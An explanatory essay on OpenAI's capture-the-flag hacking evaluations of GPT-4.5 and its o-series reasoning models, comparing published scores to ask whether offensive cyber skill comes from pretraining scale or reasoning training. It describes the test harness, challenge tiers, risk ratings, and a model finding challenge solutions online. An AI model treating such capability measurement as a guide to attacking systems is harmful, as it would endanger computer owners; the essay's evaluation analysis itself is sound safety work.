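# What the hacking-test scores of GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's o-series show about pretraining scale and reasoning training

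## Two ways of training a model, and the hacking test given to both

GPT-4.5 is a large language model that OpenAI released on 27 February 2025, and it was the company's largest model at the time. OpenAI's o-series models, released between September 2024 and April 2025, write out a long passage of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI gave both the same kind of hacking exercises as part of its safety testing, and most of the o-series models scored higher than GPT-4.5. Many readers concluded that skill at hacking comes from reasoning training rather than scale. Judging that conclusion requires knowing how the two kinds of training work and what the exercises involve.

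### Pretraining

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The training program runs the model over a huge body of text and, at each step, adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Theloss measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual token, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and one tenth gives about 2.3.

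To predict the next token well, a model needs to know grammar, facts and programming languages, and, for some documents, how a particular security flaw works. It learns some of each during pretraining, and the model that results is called the base model.

Scaling pretraining means spending more computation on it, through a model with more parameters, more text, or both. Developers do this because the gains are predictable. According to *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues observed in 2020 that the loss, a model's average error in predicting text, follows a power law in model size, amount of data and training compute, over several orders of magnitude. The loss is roughly proportional to C^(−b), where C is compute and b is a small positive constant, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same fraction. Kaplan and colleagues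 advised putting more of a growing budget into model size than into data, but work from 2022 found that the two should grow at an equal pace. The law doesn't predict how much a given drop in loss helps a model break into a computer, which has to be measured separately.

Developers train base models further before releasing them as chatbots. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer people prefer. The system card for GPT-4.5, the document in which OpenAI reports the model's safety tests, describes both methods as similar to those used for the earlier GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2025). The o-series was also trained with reinforcement learning, but with different rewards.

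### Reasoning training and inference compute

Reasoning training starts from a pretrained model. The developer gives it problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions with known results or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model writes out its intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and then a final answer. A program checks the answer, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable.

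Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one problem and gets two right. A common version of the method scores each success 1 and each failure 0, then subtracts the group's average, here 0.25. The update to the model's parameters then weights each success by +0.75 and each failure by −0.25. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The research organisation Epoch AI points out, in a primer on reasoning models, that the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model only for correct final answers. Long chains of reasoning emerged even though nobody graded the steps in between. OpenAI has disclosed less about its own algorithm. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) mostly describes the outcome: through reinforcement learning, o1 learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach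 when the current one was failing. Anyone attacking an unfamiliar computer system needs the same habits, which is a good part of why the popular reading of the scores is plausible.

A developer carries out reasoning training once, before release. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses on each task, and it depends mostly on how many tokens the model writes. The two are easy to confuse because a model with reasoning training also tends to write far more. OpenAI's results for o1 on the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-question American school mathematics exam, show scores rising with no change in training. o1 averaged 74% with a single answer per question, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when it picked from 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function. The gains came from more inference compute, helped in the last case by the scoring function.

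Thinking for longer helps a model less if it has had no reasoning training. Epoch AI notes that the original GPT-4 gained little from instructions to think for longer, and that cleverer prompts brought sharply diminishing returns. In the launch post for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had increased both training compute and reasoning at inference by another order of magnitude for o3, and that performance was still improving.

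### The models and OpenAI's account of them

OpenAI brought out the models at issue within about seven months:

- 12 September 2024: o1-preview and o1-mini, the first of the reasoning models, with a system card by OpenAI (2024).
- 5 December 2024: o1, the successor to o1-preview.
- 31 January 2025: o3-mini, which OpenAI (2025) again puts down to large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought.
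- 2 February 2025: deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes reports. It runs on an early version of o3, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025).
- 27 February 2025: GPT-4.5, the only model here outside the o-series.
- 16 April 2025: o3 and o4-mini.

Deep research was built from a reasoning model and was also trained like one. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes training it on real tasks with a web browser and the Python programming language, using the same reinforcement learning methods as for o1.

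In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI says it is scaling two "paradigms", unsupervised learning (here, pretraining) and chain-of-thought reasoning. According to OpenAI, more pretraining gives a model a more accurate picture of the world, fewer hallucinations (confident false statements) and better associative thinking. Chain-of-thought reasoning lets a model handle complex problems in science, mathematics and logic. GPT-4.5 was the next step in scaling pretraining. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) places o1 and o3-mini in the reasoning paradigm and says that GPT-4.5 "doesn't think before it responds".

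Hacking appears on neither side of this division and is hard to place. An attacker needs to know a lot about software and its typical flaws, which seems to depend on pretraining, and to work through a long chain of dependent steps, which seems to depend on reasoning. OpenAI's launch figures for related skills don't fit the division clearly either. GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on the AIME against 9.3% for GPT-4o, so mathematics improved a good deal without reasoning training, though o3-mini at its high setting reached 87.3%. In programming, the order depended on the test. o3-mini led GPT-4.5 by 61.0% to 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, but GPT-4.5 led by 32.6% to 10.8% on SWE-Lancer Diamond, a set of paid freelance jobs.

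In its launch post for GPT-4.5, OpenAI called the two paradigms complementary and predicted that models with more pretraining would make a stronger foundation for reasoning. Mark Chen, a research executive at the company, told the technology publication Big Technology that a model cannot "go in blind and just learn reasoning from scratch". The o-series models were also pretrained, as OpenAI (2024) confirms for o1 and o1-mini in the December 2024 system card. The hacking scores therefore compare a model that had a great deal of pretraining with a family of models that had both pretraining and reasoning training.

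OpenAI announced in April 2025 that the two lines were converging. Its *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5, released that summer, as a single system combining the best of the earlier models. The notes schedule GPT-4.5's removal from ChatGPT for June 2026 and o3's for August 2026. Early 2025 was therefore an unusual period in which OpenAI sold both a very large model of the old kind and several reasoning models, and had run the same family of tests on all of them.

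### The capture-the-flag test

The hacking exercises were capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. A CTF challenge is a deliberately vulnerable system with a secret string of text, the flag, hidden inside, and solving it means recovering the flag. There are CTF competitions for students and for professionals.

In a very easy, made-up challenge, a practice machine hosts a bakery's website. The page's source code contains a leftover comment in scrambled letters. Shifting each letter three places back in the alphabet reveals the address of a forgotten staff page, which displays the flag, flag{fresh_bread}. The solver has to check the source code, recognise the cipher, and realise that the decoded text is an address rather than the flag. Harder challenges follow the same pattern, with real software flaws in place of the cipher.

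OpenAI assembled more than 100 publicly available challenges from five categories:

- Web application exploitation: the flag sits on a machine running vulnerable software, and the solver must exploit that software over the network.
- Reverse engineering: the solver takes a finished program apart to find the weakness that leads to the flag.
- Binary and network exploitation, or "pwn" in hackers' slang: the solver finds inputs that make a running program misbehave and give up the flag.
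- Cryptography: the flag is in encrypted form, or a remote system guards it with cryptography.
- Miscellaneous: anything else, from general problem-solving to advanced security techniques.

A security expert on OpenAI's staff sorted the challenges by required skill into high-school, collegiate and professional tiers. Each collegiate and professional challenge had to involve at least two linked exploitation steps and have a solution that couldn't be copied from a textbook. OpenAI applied these requirements less strictly to the high-school tier, which, according to the o1 card, did not affect the company's risk ratings.

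A language model can only produce text, so it needs a harness, which is software that gives it a prompt and tools, runs the commands it writes, and returns the results. OpenAI's harness connected each model to a machine with no graphical screen that ran Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common attack tools. In each round, the model writes a command and reads the result. OpenAI allowed o1 up to 60 rounds per attempt. A rollout is one complete attempt at one challenge, and OpenAI ran 16 rollouts of GPT-4.5 on every challenge.

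There are two common ways to score rollouts. Pass@1 is the share of challenges that a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@12, which OpenAI reported for this test, is the share that it solves at least once in twelve attempts. Pass@12 can be much higher than pass@1. For example, a model with a one-in-ten chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt has about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in twelve.

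### Why the source of the skill matters

OpenAI used the CTF results to help decide how dangerous a model was. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, then rated models low, medium, high or critical. According to the page for OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, the company could deploy a model only if it rated medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if it rated high or below. GPT-4.5 and o1 both rated low for cybersecurity. About a year later, in March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for high cyber capability. OpenAI had revised the framework in between, so the two ratings are not on quite the same scale, but they clearly show a rise in cyber capability.

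A developer watching for that kind of change needs to know which training runs are likely to cause it. If hacking skill grows mainly with pretraining, caution is needed at the next very large pretraining run, and the budget for that run gives some advance warning. If reasoning training can add the skill to an existing base model, there may be little warning. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 cost only about $1 million, while leading laboratories often spend tens of millions on pretraining one model. Anyone tracking only pretraining compute would miss a reinforcement learning stage of that size.

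Further training can change a model's CTF scores while its pretraining stays fixed. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters rose from 22.0% to 31.9% pass@1 after fine-tuning on just 486 recorded attempts at CTF challenges. The model practiced the task directly and did not receive o-series-style reasoning training, so the result is weak evidence about what changed OpenAI's scores. It does show that pretraining compute alone is not enough to predict CTF scores. Model size also mattered, as the larger models in the experiment started from higher scores and gained more from the extra training.

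Forecasting from compute might still work if it covered both pretraining and reinforcement learning. OpenAI said of o3 that performance improved with more compute in large-scale reinforcement learning, as it had in pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate for reinforcement learning also follow predictable power laws in training compute. But the paper reports finding few earlier studies of the question, and a developer in early 2025 had even less evidence to use.

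## The scores OpenAI published

OpenAI published its CTF scores in the system card for each release, so comparing them requires six documents that appeared over eight months. The card for deep research, which solved 47% of the professional challenges without using the web, came out on 25 February 2025. The card for GPT-4.5, which solved 2%, followed two days later. No two models released that winter were further apart on the professional challenges, but the other scores are more mixed.

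### How OpenAI ran the test

OpenAI ran every model through its harness on a Kali Linux machine. For GPT-4.5's test set, it accepted a challenge only if it came with a working environment and a rough solution guide or script. The guide is good evidence that the challenge can be solved, but it also means an answer may be online. For this reason, OpenAI (2025) reported only CTF scores reached without web browsing in the system card for o3 and o4-mini. It tested deep research both with and without browsing. For the runs without browsing, OpenAI checked that every challenge was still solvable and downloaded any necessary software packages in advance.

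Scoring is all or nothing, so a model that finds the flaw but gets the last command wrong scores zero, the same as one that made no progress. Repeated attempts soften this a little. For deep research, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI ran 16 rollouts on each challenge and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", which it did not explain. The usual method averages over every choice of 12 rollouts from the 16. A challenge solved in only one rollout then counts as three quarters solved, because a random 12 has a 12 in 16 chance of including that rollout. If OpenAI instead took the most favourable 12, the same challenge would count as fully solved. The two methods agree once a model has solved a challenge in five rollouts, because any 12 must then include a success.

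Pass@12 is a generous measure, especially for hard challenges. OpenAI reports that deep research, with browsing on, solved 92% of the high-school challenges within twelve attempts and 63% in a single attempt. On the professional tier it solved 70% and 30%, in some cases by using solutions it found online. Safety testers have good reason to prefer pass@12, since a real attacker can usually try more than once, but a high score doesn't mean the model is reliable.

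OpenAI labels the scores for o1, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 "post-mitigation", which means they come from the versions that users get, with safety training. It also says the scores are probably lower bounds, because better tools or prompts might have raised them.

### The scores

GPT-4o is the natural baseline for GPT-4.5 because neither model had reasoning training and OpenAI describes GPT-4.5 as building on GPT-4o. GPT-4o's scores, published in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), come from an earlier version of the test. OpenAI gave GPT-4o 10 attempts at each of 172 challenges, with up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It later gave o1 and o3-mini 12 attempts and up to 60 rounds.

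| Model | Date of system card | Reasoning training | High school | Collegiate | Professional | Cybersecurity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | No | 19% | 0% | 1% | Low |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 46% | 13% | 13% | Low |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Yes | 61% | 21% | 21% | Low |
| Deep research, no browsing | February 2025 | Yes | 82% | 55% | 47% | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 53% | 16% | 2% | Low |
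| o3, no browsing | April 2025 | Yes | 89% | 68% | 59% | Below High |
| o4-mini, no browsing | April 2025 | Yes | 80% | 55% | 41% | Below High |

Every score is pass@12 except GPT-4o's, which is pass@10. The two missing attempts can't explain much of the gap between GPT-4o and the other models. If a model solves a challenge with probability p on each independent attempt, going from ten attempts to twelve raises its chance of at least one success by (1−p)^10 − (1−p)^12, which is never more than about 0.07. So two more attempts would have added at most about seven points to GPT-4o's expected score on any tier. The tighter limit on rounds may have lowered its score more, particularly on long challenges, but the published figures don't show by how much.

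### High school and collegiate

On both the high-school and collegiate challenges, GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest pretrained model, scored between o1 and o3-mini, two reasoning models that were at most three months old. It solved 53% of the high-school challenges, seven percentage points more than o1 and eight fewer than o3-mini. On the collegiate challenges, it was three points ahead of o1 and five behind o3-mini.

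The big jump on these tiers is between o3-mini and the next model up, which scored 80% on the high-school tier, against o3-mini's 61%, and 55% on the collegiate tier, against 21%. Deep research, o3 and o4-mini are above that gap, while GPT-4.5, o1 and o3-mini are below it. Reasoning training can't be what separates the two groups, because o1 and o3-mini had it and still scored close to GPT-4.5.

It is unclear how much weight the high-school scores deserve. OpenAI left that tier out of its risk ratings and dropped it altogether within half a year of GPT-4.5's release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models whose parameters anyone can download, says the high-school challenges had become too easy to be informative about cybersecurity risk. The collegiate tier still separated the models at that point, and o3 still had the best score on it.

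### Professional

GPT-4.5 scored well below o1 and o3-mini only on the professional tier, where it solved 2% of the challenges, compared with 13% for o1 and 21% for o3-mini.

o1 and o3-mini each scored the same on the professional challenges as on the collegiate ones, to the nearest point. Deep research lost eight points between the two tiers, o3 lost nine and o4-mini lost 14. GPT-4.5 also lost 14 points, but that took it from 16 to 2, so it failed almost all of the professional challenges.

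The tiers reflect the skill a human solver would need, so a higher tier isn't necessarily harder for a model. For o1 and o3-mini, the professional tier was apparently no harder than the collegiate one. GPT-4o scored 1% on the professional tier and 0% on the collegiate one, though a difference that small may be chance.

The comparison with o1 therefore depends on the tier. On the professional tier, o1 solved more than six times as many challenges as GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 was slightly ahead on the other two, and averaging the three tiers equally gives 24% for both models. A reader with only these two sets of scores would not conclude that reasoning models are better at hacking in general, but might conclude that they are better at whatever the professional challenges require. That claim is narrower but arguably more important for safety.

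The other four reasoning models in the table beat GPT-4.5 on every tier, so they rank above it however the tiers are weighted. o3 leads by 36 points on the high-school tier, 52 on the collegiate and 57 on the professional. Even o3-mini, which OpenAI describes as a faster model that is particularly good at coding, leads by 5 to 19 points.

### What changed from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 scored 34 points higher than GPT-4o on the high-school tier and 16 higher on the collegiate tier, but only one higher on the professional tier. The high-school gain is far too large to result from the two extra attempts. GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training, so whatever else changed between the two models, OpenAI made its successor to GPT-4o much better at easy hacking challenges and somewhat better at medium-difficulty ones without it.

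GPT-4.5's gain on the professional tier may not be real, since one percentage point in a tier of 50 challenges is only half a challenge. GPT-4o's near-zero score there doesn't show that the tier was too hard to register improvement, because GPT-4o also scored near zero on the collegiate tier, where GPT-4.5 reached 16%. The professional tier may still have been hard enough to hide some progress, but o1 had already scored well above zero on it.

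o1 gained 27 points over the same GPT-4o scores on the high-school tier, 13 on the collegiate and 12 on the professional. GPT-4.5's gains were larger on the two easier tiers and much smaller on the hardest. This difference is probably the most informative pattern in the table, because the two models' overall gains over GPT-4o were similar. But the gains are measured from old GPT-4o scores, which OpenAI thought might be too low because the test set had changed slightly since.

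### The spread within the o-series

The reasoning models' scores differ more from one another than o1's do from GPT-4.5's. In just over four months, from o1 to o3, the score rose by 43 points on the high-school tier, 55 on the collegiate and 46 on the professional, where it went from 13% to 59%.

OpenAI's explanations for these differences have little to do with knowledge of hacking. In the April 2025 card, OpenAI attributed the improvement in o3 and o4-mini to better tool use and an ability to make use of long rollouts. In December 2024, it reported that o1 scored below its predecessor, o1-preview, on all three tiers (OpenAI has published two sets of scores for o1-preview, which differ slightly). It attributed most of that gap to o1-preview being better at following instructions. Both explanations are brief and come without supporting data, but they suggest that the test partly measures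 ordinary competence as an agent, such as issuing commands correctly, doing what the prompt asks, and still making progress after dozens of steps.

OpenAI reports that o1 often began with a reasonable strategy and could correct mistakes in its code, but sometimes carried out good ideas badly, stayed with a strategy that had failed, or missed the key insight a challenge required. The GPT-4.5 card doesn't describe what went wrong. The model's 2% score could come from missing knowledge, clumsy use of the tools, or giving up early, and each explanation would affect the popular reading differently.

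### Risk ratings

OpenAI used the scores as one of its "indicators". Under the version of the Preparedness Framework in force until April 2025, the company compared each indicator with a threshold, and its Safety Advisory Group then decided on a rating. OpenAI rated o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 Low and explained each rating in nearly the same words, saying that the model did not advance the exploitation of real-world vulnerabilities enough to count as Medium.

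Deep research was the first model that OpenAI rated Medium for cybersecurity. It passed the Medium threshold on the CTF test without browsing, and it stayed under the High threshold even when OpenAI allowed browsing and counted the attempts in which the model found solutions online. In the card, OpenAI described the collegiate score as nearly three times o1's. If the 13% in o1's own card is right, deep research's 55% is more than four times o1's score.

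The ratings are coarse and add little to the scores as evidence about training. o3-mini solved ten times as many professional challenges as GPT-4.5 and received the same rating. The ratings do show that OpenAI saw a change that mattered between o3-mini and deep research, both reasoning models.

OpenAI qualified the Medium rating by pointing out how CTF challenges differ from real attacks. Someone solving a challenge has a single well-defined task, a hint about how to approach it, and the knowledge that a vulnerability exists. A real attacker has to pick out the important weaknesses from many unimportant ones, chain several together over a long operation, and avoid detection throughout. Most CTF challenges cover only a small part of this. OpenAI concluded that releasing deep research posed no significant risk to the general public, and said it would add more CTF challenges and build a more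 realistic test.

OpenAI assessed o3 and o4-mini under the revised framework and reported only that neither model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, so their entries in the table are not directly comparable with the older ratings. They fell short partly because neither did well enough on the professional challenges, though o3 solved 59% of them.

### OpenAI's summary of GPT-4.5

In the first version of the card, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 performed below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of its preparedness evaluations, and that it brought no new frontier capabilities compared with earlier reasoning models. This remark summarizes all the preparedness evaluations, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, persuasion, and the model's ability to act autonomously, as well as hacking. On the CTF test, GPT-4.5 scored below o3-mini and deep research on every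 tier, but below o1 only on the professional tier.

The same passage originally began by calling GPT-4.5 "not a frontier model". OpenAI deleted that line within hours, for unclear reasons, according to Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but ‘Orion’s’ capabilities already lag competitors*. *GPT-4.5*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, also notes that the updated card lacks the line, and argues that GPT-4.5 is a frontier model because it was the largest model the public had been able to try. The deletion does not affect the scores, but quotations from the card may differ depending on which version the writer used.

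Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had prepared people for unimpressive results by announcing that GPT-4.5 "isn't a reasoning model and won't crush benchmarks", as Kahn reports. Many early users also found it weaker than o1 and o3-mini at mathematics, coding and logic. Anyone who then read the CTF scores would have had little reason to look closely at the two tiers on which GPT-4.5 beat o1.

### The cyber range

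OpenAI introduced a more realistic test with o3 and o4-mini: a cyber range, which is a simulated network where the model has to carry out a whole attack. Working alone or with hints, o1, o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini all failed both of the range's scenarios. When given partial solution code, o3 and o4-mini completed both scenarios, while o1 and o3-mini completed only the simpler one. OpenAI reported no result for GPT-4.5, although it had been available for seven weeks, so the range can't help compare GPT-4.5 with the o-series.

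## The argument from the scores to a cause

Commentators usually put the argument in one sentence: the reasoning models scored higher, so reasoning training is what makes a model good at hacking. In full, it has four premises:

1. The scores measure the same skill under the same conditions.
2. The differences between the scores are larger than chance would produce.
3. GPT-4.5 had much more pretraining than the o-series models.
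4. Apart from that, the models differed only in reasoning training.

The conclusion is that reasoning training, and not pretraining scale, is the source of offensive skill.

The argument needs fair conditions and gaps too big to be luck. It also needs the premise that GPT-4.5 had more pretraining than o1, because the case against scale depends on the model with more pretraining having scored lower. If o1 had had just as much, its lead would still be evidence for reasoning training, but it would not be evidence about scale, which would be the same for both models. The last premise excludes confounds, such as better training data or more practice with command-line tools, which could raise one model's score for an unrelated reason.

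The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true. They establish at most that adding reasoning training to a smaller model helped more than enlarging the model did. Both changes could still have helped a great deal.

### The experiment that would test it

To separate the effects of pretraining scale and reasoning training, an experimenter would test four models, with smaller or larger pretraining, each with and without reasoning training, and hold everything else constant. Statisticians call this a two-by-two factorial design. OpenAI's published scores roughly fill three of the four cells. The table gives the share of challenges solved on the high-school, collegiate and professional tiers, in that order.

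| | No reasoning training | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller pretraining | GPT-4o: 19%, 0%, 1% | o1: 46%, 13%, 13% |
| Larger pretraining | GPT-4.5: 53%, 16%, 2% | Reasoning version of GPT-4.5: no published score |

Putting o1 in the same row as GPT-4o assumes that OpenAI built both on the same or very similar base models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* treats o1 as GPT-4o plus reasoning training, but describes this as a best guess.

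GPT-4o and o1 differ in reasoning training, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 differ in pretraining. Most readers compare GPT-4.5 with o1, which differ in both.

Comparing o1 directly with GPT-4.5 shows which model gained more over GPT-4o, but not how much either gained. On the professional tier, o1 leads GPT-4.5 by 11 points because o1 gained 12 points over GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 gained 1. Gains of 60 and 49 points would have produced the same lead.

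The diagonal argument leads to a conclusion few people would accept when it is applied to SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On GPT-4.5* lists scores of 62.5% for GPT-4.5, 47% for o1 and 38.2% for GPT-4o. Someone comparing only GPT-4.5 with o1 would conclude that factual knowledge comes from pretraining and not at all from reasoning training. But o1 scored about nine points higher than GPT-4o, so something in o1's training, or in the way it works through a question, apparently helped with facts too.

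The two comparisons that start from GPT-4o are therefore the informative ones, although neither perfectly isolates a single cause. OpenAI attributes GPT-4.5 to changes in architecture and optimization as well as more compute and data, and says it also scaled up post-training.

The fourth cell, a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5, would have settled a good deal, and in February 2025 many people expected OpenAI to fill it. OpenAI hinted that it would add reasoning to GPT-4.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025). The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet* predicted that the model would be the basis for GPT-5 and o4. About six weeks after the release, OpenAI instead announced that it would retire GPT-4.5, as the blogger tmychow recounts in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*.

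Cost is a likely reason that OpenAI has not released a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) gives GPT-4.5's price as $150 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1. Reasoning models also write many more tokens per task. Mowshowitz thought that a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5 might be too expensive to serve. Interconnects speculated that OpenAI might already have trained one privately and used it to teach smaller models. If so, OpenAI has not published that model's CTF scores.

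GPT-5 can't substitute for the missing model because, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it had less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. A later, larger reasoning model wouldn't work either, because its data, architecture and reasoning training would all differ from those of the other three models.

### Why the missing score matters

In an invented example, a small model without reasoning training solves 5% of the challenges on a hacking test. Scaling up its pretraining raises the score to 10%, while giving it reasoning training instead raises the score to 20%. OpenAI's professional scores follow the same pattern, with reasoning training well ahead. The score of a large model with reasoning training depends on how the two effects combine.

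| | Effects add | Effects multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Small pretraining, no reasoning training | 5% | 5% |
| Large pretraining, no reasoning training | 10% | 10% |
| Small pretraining, reasoning training | 20% | 20% |
| Large pretraining, reasoning training | 25% | 40% |

If the effects add, more pretraining raises the score by 5 points and reasoning training raises it by 15, whether or not the model has already had the other. A model with both would score 25%. If the effects multiply, more pretraining doubles the score and reasoning training quadruples it, so a model with both would score 40%.

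The first three rows can't distinguish these worlds, and the difference matters a lot to a developer. Once reasoning training is in place, a bigger pretraining run adds 5 points in the additive world and 20 in the multiplicative one, which is more than the 15 that reasoning training gave the small model. In the multiplicative world, a safety team that had dismissed scale after comparing 10% with 20% would badly underestimate the larger reasoning model.

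If the effects of pretraining and reasoning training multiply, it isn't clear what it would mean to call one of them the source of the skill. Suppose the score rises from 5% to 40%. Scaling up pretraining first adds 5 points, and reasoning training then adds 30. In the reverse order, reasoning training adds 15 points and pretraining adds 20. Both ways of dividing the gain are correct, so which kind of training contributed more depends on the order in which they are counted.

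In statistics, two causes interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to reporting medical studies, uses the example of oral contraceptives and a genetic mutation, each of which raises the risk of blood clots. It advises researchers to compare the joint effect of two such causes with their separate effects. For GPT-4.5 and o1, only the separate effects are available.

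Whether an interaction exists also depends on the unit of measurement. In the additive world above, reasoning training always adds 15 points, so there is no interaction in points. But there is one in ratios, because reasoning training multiplies the small model's score by 4 and the large model's by only 2.5. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that when both factors affect the outcome, the effect of one will always vary with the other when measured as a difference, as a ratio, or both. Asking whether pretraining scale and reasoning training interact is therefore too vague, and it is better to ask what a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 would have scored.

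OpenAI's real figures don't settle that. On the professional tier, adding the two gains to GPT-4o's 1% gives 14% for the missing model, hardly better than o1. Multiplying them gives 26%, which would have beaten o3-mini. Even the 26% is unreliable, because it depends on GPT-4o's tiny score. If that score was 0.5% before rounding, the forecast doubles to 52%. On the high-school tier, adding gives 80% and multiplying gives an impossible 128%, so the effects can't simply multiply on every tier.

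There are other possibilities besides these two. *Power for tests of interaction* sets out ten hypothetical pairs of causes, whose joint effects range from less than additive to more than multiplicative. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom TheZvi quotes, suggested an extreme case when he called GPT-4.5 "one input in a nearly fixed proportions production function". In that case, more of one input is useless until there is enough of the other, as extra bicycle frames are useless without wheels. GPT-4.5's 2% on the professional tier would then show only that reasoning was the scarce input, and more pretraining could still raise scores once there was enough reasoning.

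Controlled experiments on small models have found that more pretraining can either increase or reduce the gains from reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the gains grew with pretraining in chess models. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that they shrank once pretraining had covered most of the task.

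### Three claims about scale

"It was reasoning, not scale" can mean that scale alone was not enough, that scale contributed nothing, or that reasoning training would work on any base model. These claims are easy to confuse, but the scores support some much more strongly than others.

Most of the informed commentary makes only the weak claim that scale alone was not enough. Interconnects concluded that scaling pretraining alone would not bring the same breakthroughs as the reasoning models. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, McLysaght and colleagues, 2025) attributes recent advances across many fields mainly to reasoning training and improvements at inference, "rather than simply training larger models". The best evidence on hacking comes from the test's professional tier, where o1 clearly improved on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 barely did. If the measurements are sound, OpenAI's largest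 pretraining run did not produce a skill that a smaller model with reasoning training had.

In Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025), Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, infers from o1's lead over GPT-4.5 on most problems that pretraining "isn't the optimal place to spend compute in 2025". The comparison is reasonable for this purpose, even though the models differ in both pretraining scale and reasoning training, because a company with a limited budget may have to choose between the two.

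The compute figures strengthen McGrew's case. Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining, and argues that the same compute spent on more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. It reports that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48% for GPT-4o to 77% for o1 at its high setting. GPT-4.5, by contrast, used ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes. But the best use of compute in 2025 may not be the best use later. McGrew added that pretraining "isn't dead" and would become worthwhile again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

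The strong reading of the scores is that scale contributed nothing. The machine learning author Andriy Burkov came close to this view in April 2025, when he wrote that for a model without reasoning training, "increasing its size no longer provides benefits" (reposted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025). He cited GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 as proof. The scores on the professional tier are again the best evidence for the strong reading.

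Burkov's claim is wrong as a general statement, at least if GPT-4.5's gains came from its size. GPT-4.5 clearly beat GPT-4o on the two easier hacking tiers. Willison reports that it also scored 45% on a programming benchmark, compared with 23.1% for GPT-4o. A narrower claim, that extra size didn't help with the hardest hacking challenges, fits the scores much better.

Burkov was also comparing GPT-4.5 with what people had hoped for, which is a poor way to measure the effect of scale. tmychow tried to isolate that effect using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months in 2024. They range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and presumably had similar training methods. tmychow extrapolated from how their benchmark scores rose with pretraining compute and found GPT-4.5 on the trend or slightly above it. tmychow attributes the disappointment to the many improved models that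 had come out since GPT-4. The extrapolation relies on an estimate of GPT-4's compute and does not cover hacking, but it does compare models with different amounts of pretraining compute.

Other versions of the strong reading involve no comparison. monkfrom.earth's *Nobody Trained GPT-5.5 to Hack. It Beat Human Cyber Experts Anyway*, a blog post about a later OpenAI model, says, "They trained it to think, and the hacking fell out." GPT-5.5 also had pretraining, so its success can't show which kind of training was responsible. The step from GPT-4o to o1 would have been a better example, if the two do share a base model.

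The claim that reasoning training would work on any base model is stronger still. VentureBeat's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price* quotes Karpathy making a weaker version of it, that for mathematics and code, reasoning training works better "even if it is on top of an older base model". The older base he had in mind was about as capable as GPT-4, which is already a strong model.

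The most favourable evidence is that o3-mini did much better than GPT-4o on the professional hacking challenges, even though it scored only 15% on SimpleQA, far below GPT-4o. Evidently a model can do fairly well at hacking with relatively little factual knowledge about the world. The AI commentator Nathan Labenz, quoted by TheZvi, similarly concluded from the SimpleQA results that a small model can learn to reason well, but that comprehensive world knowledge requires a large one.

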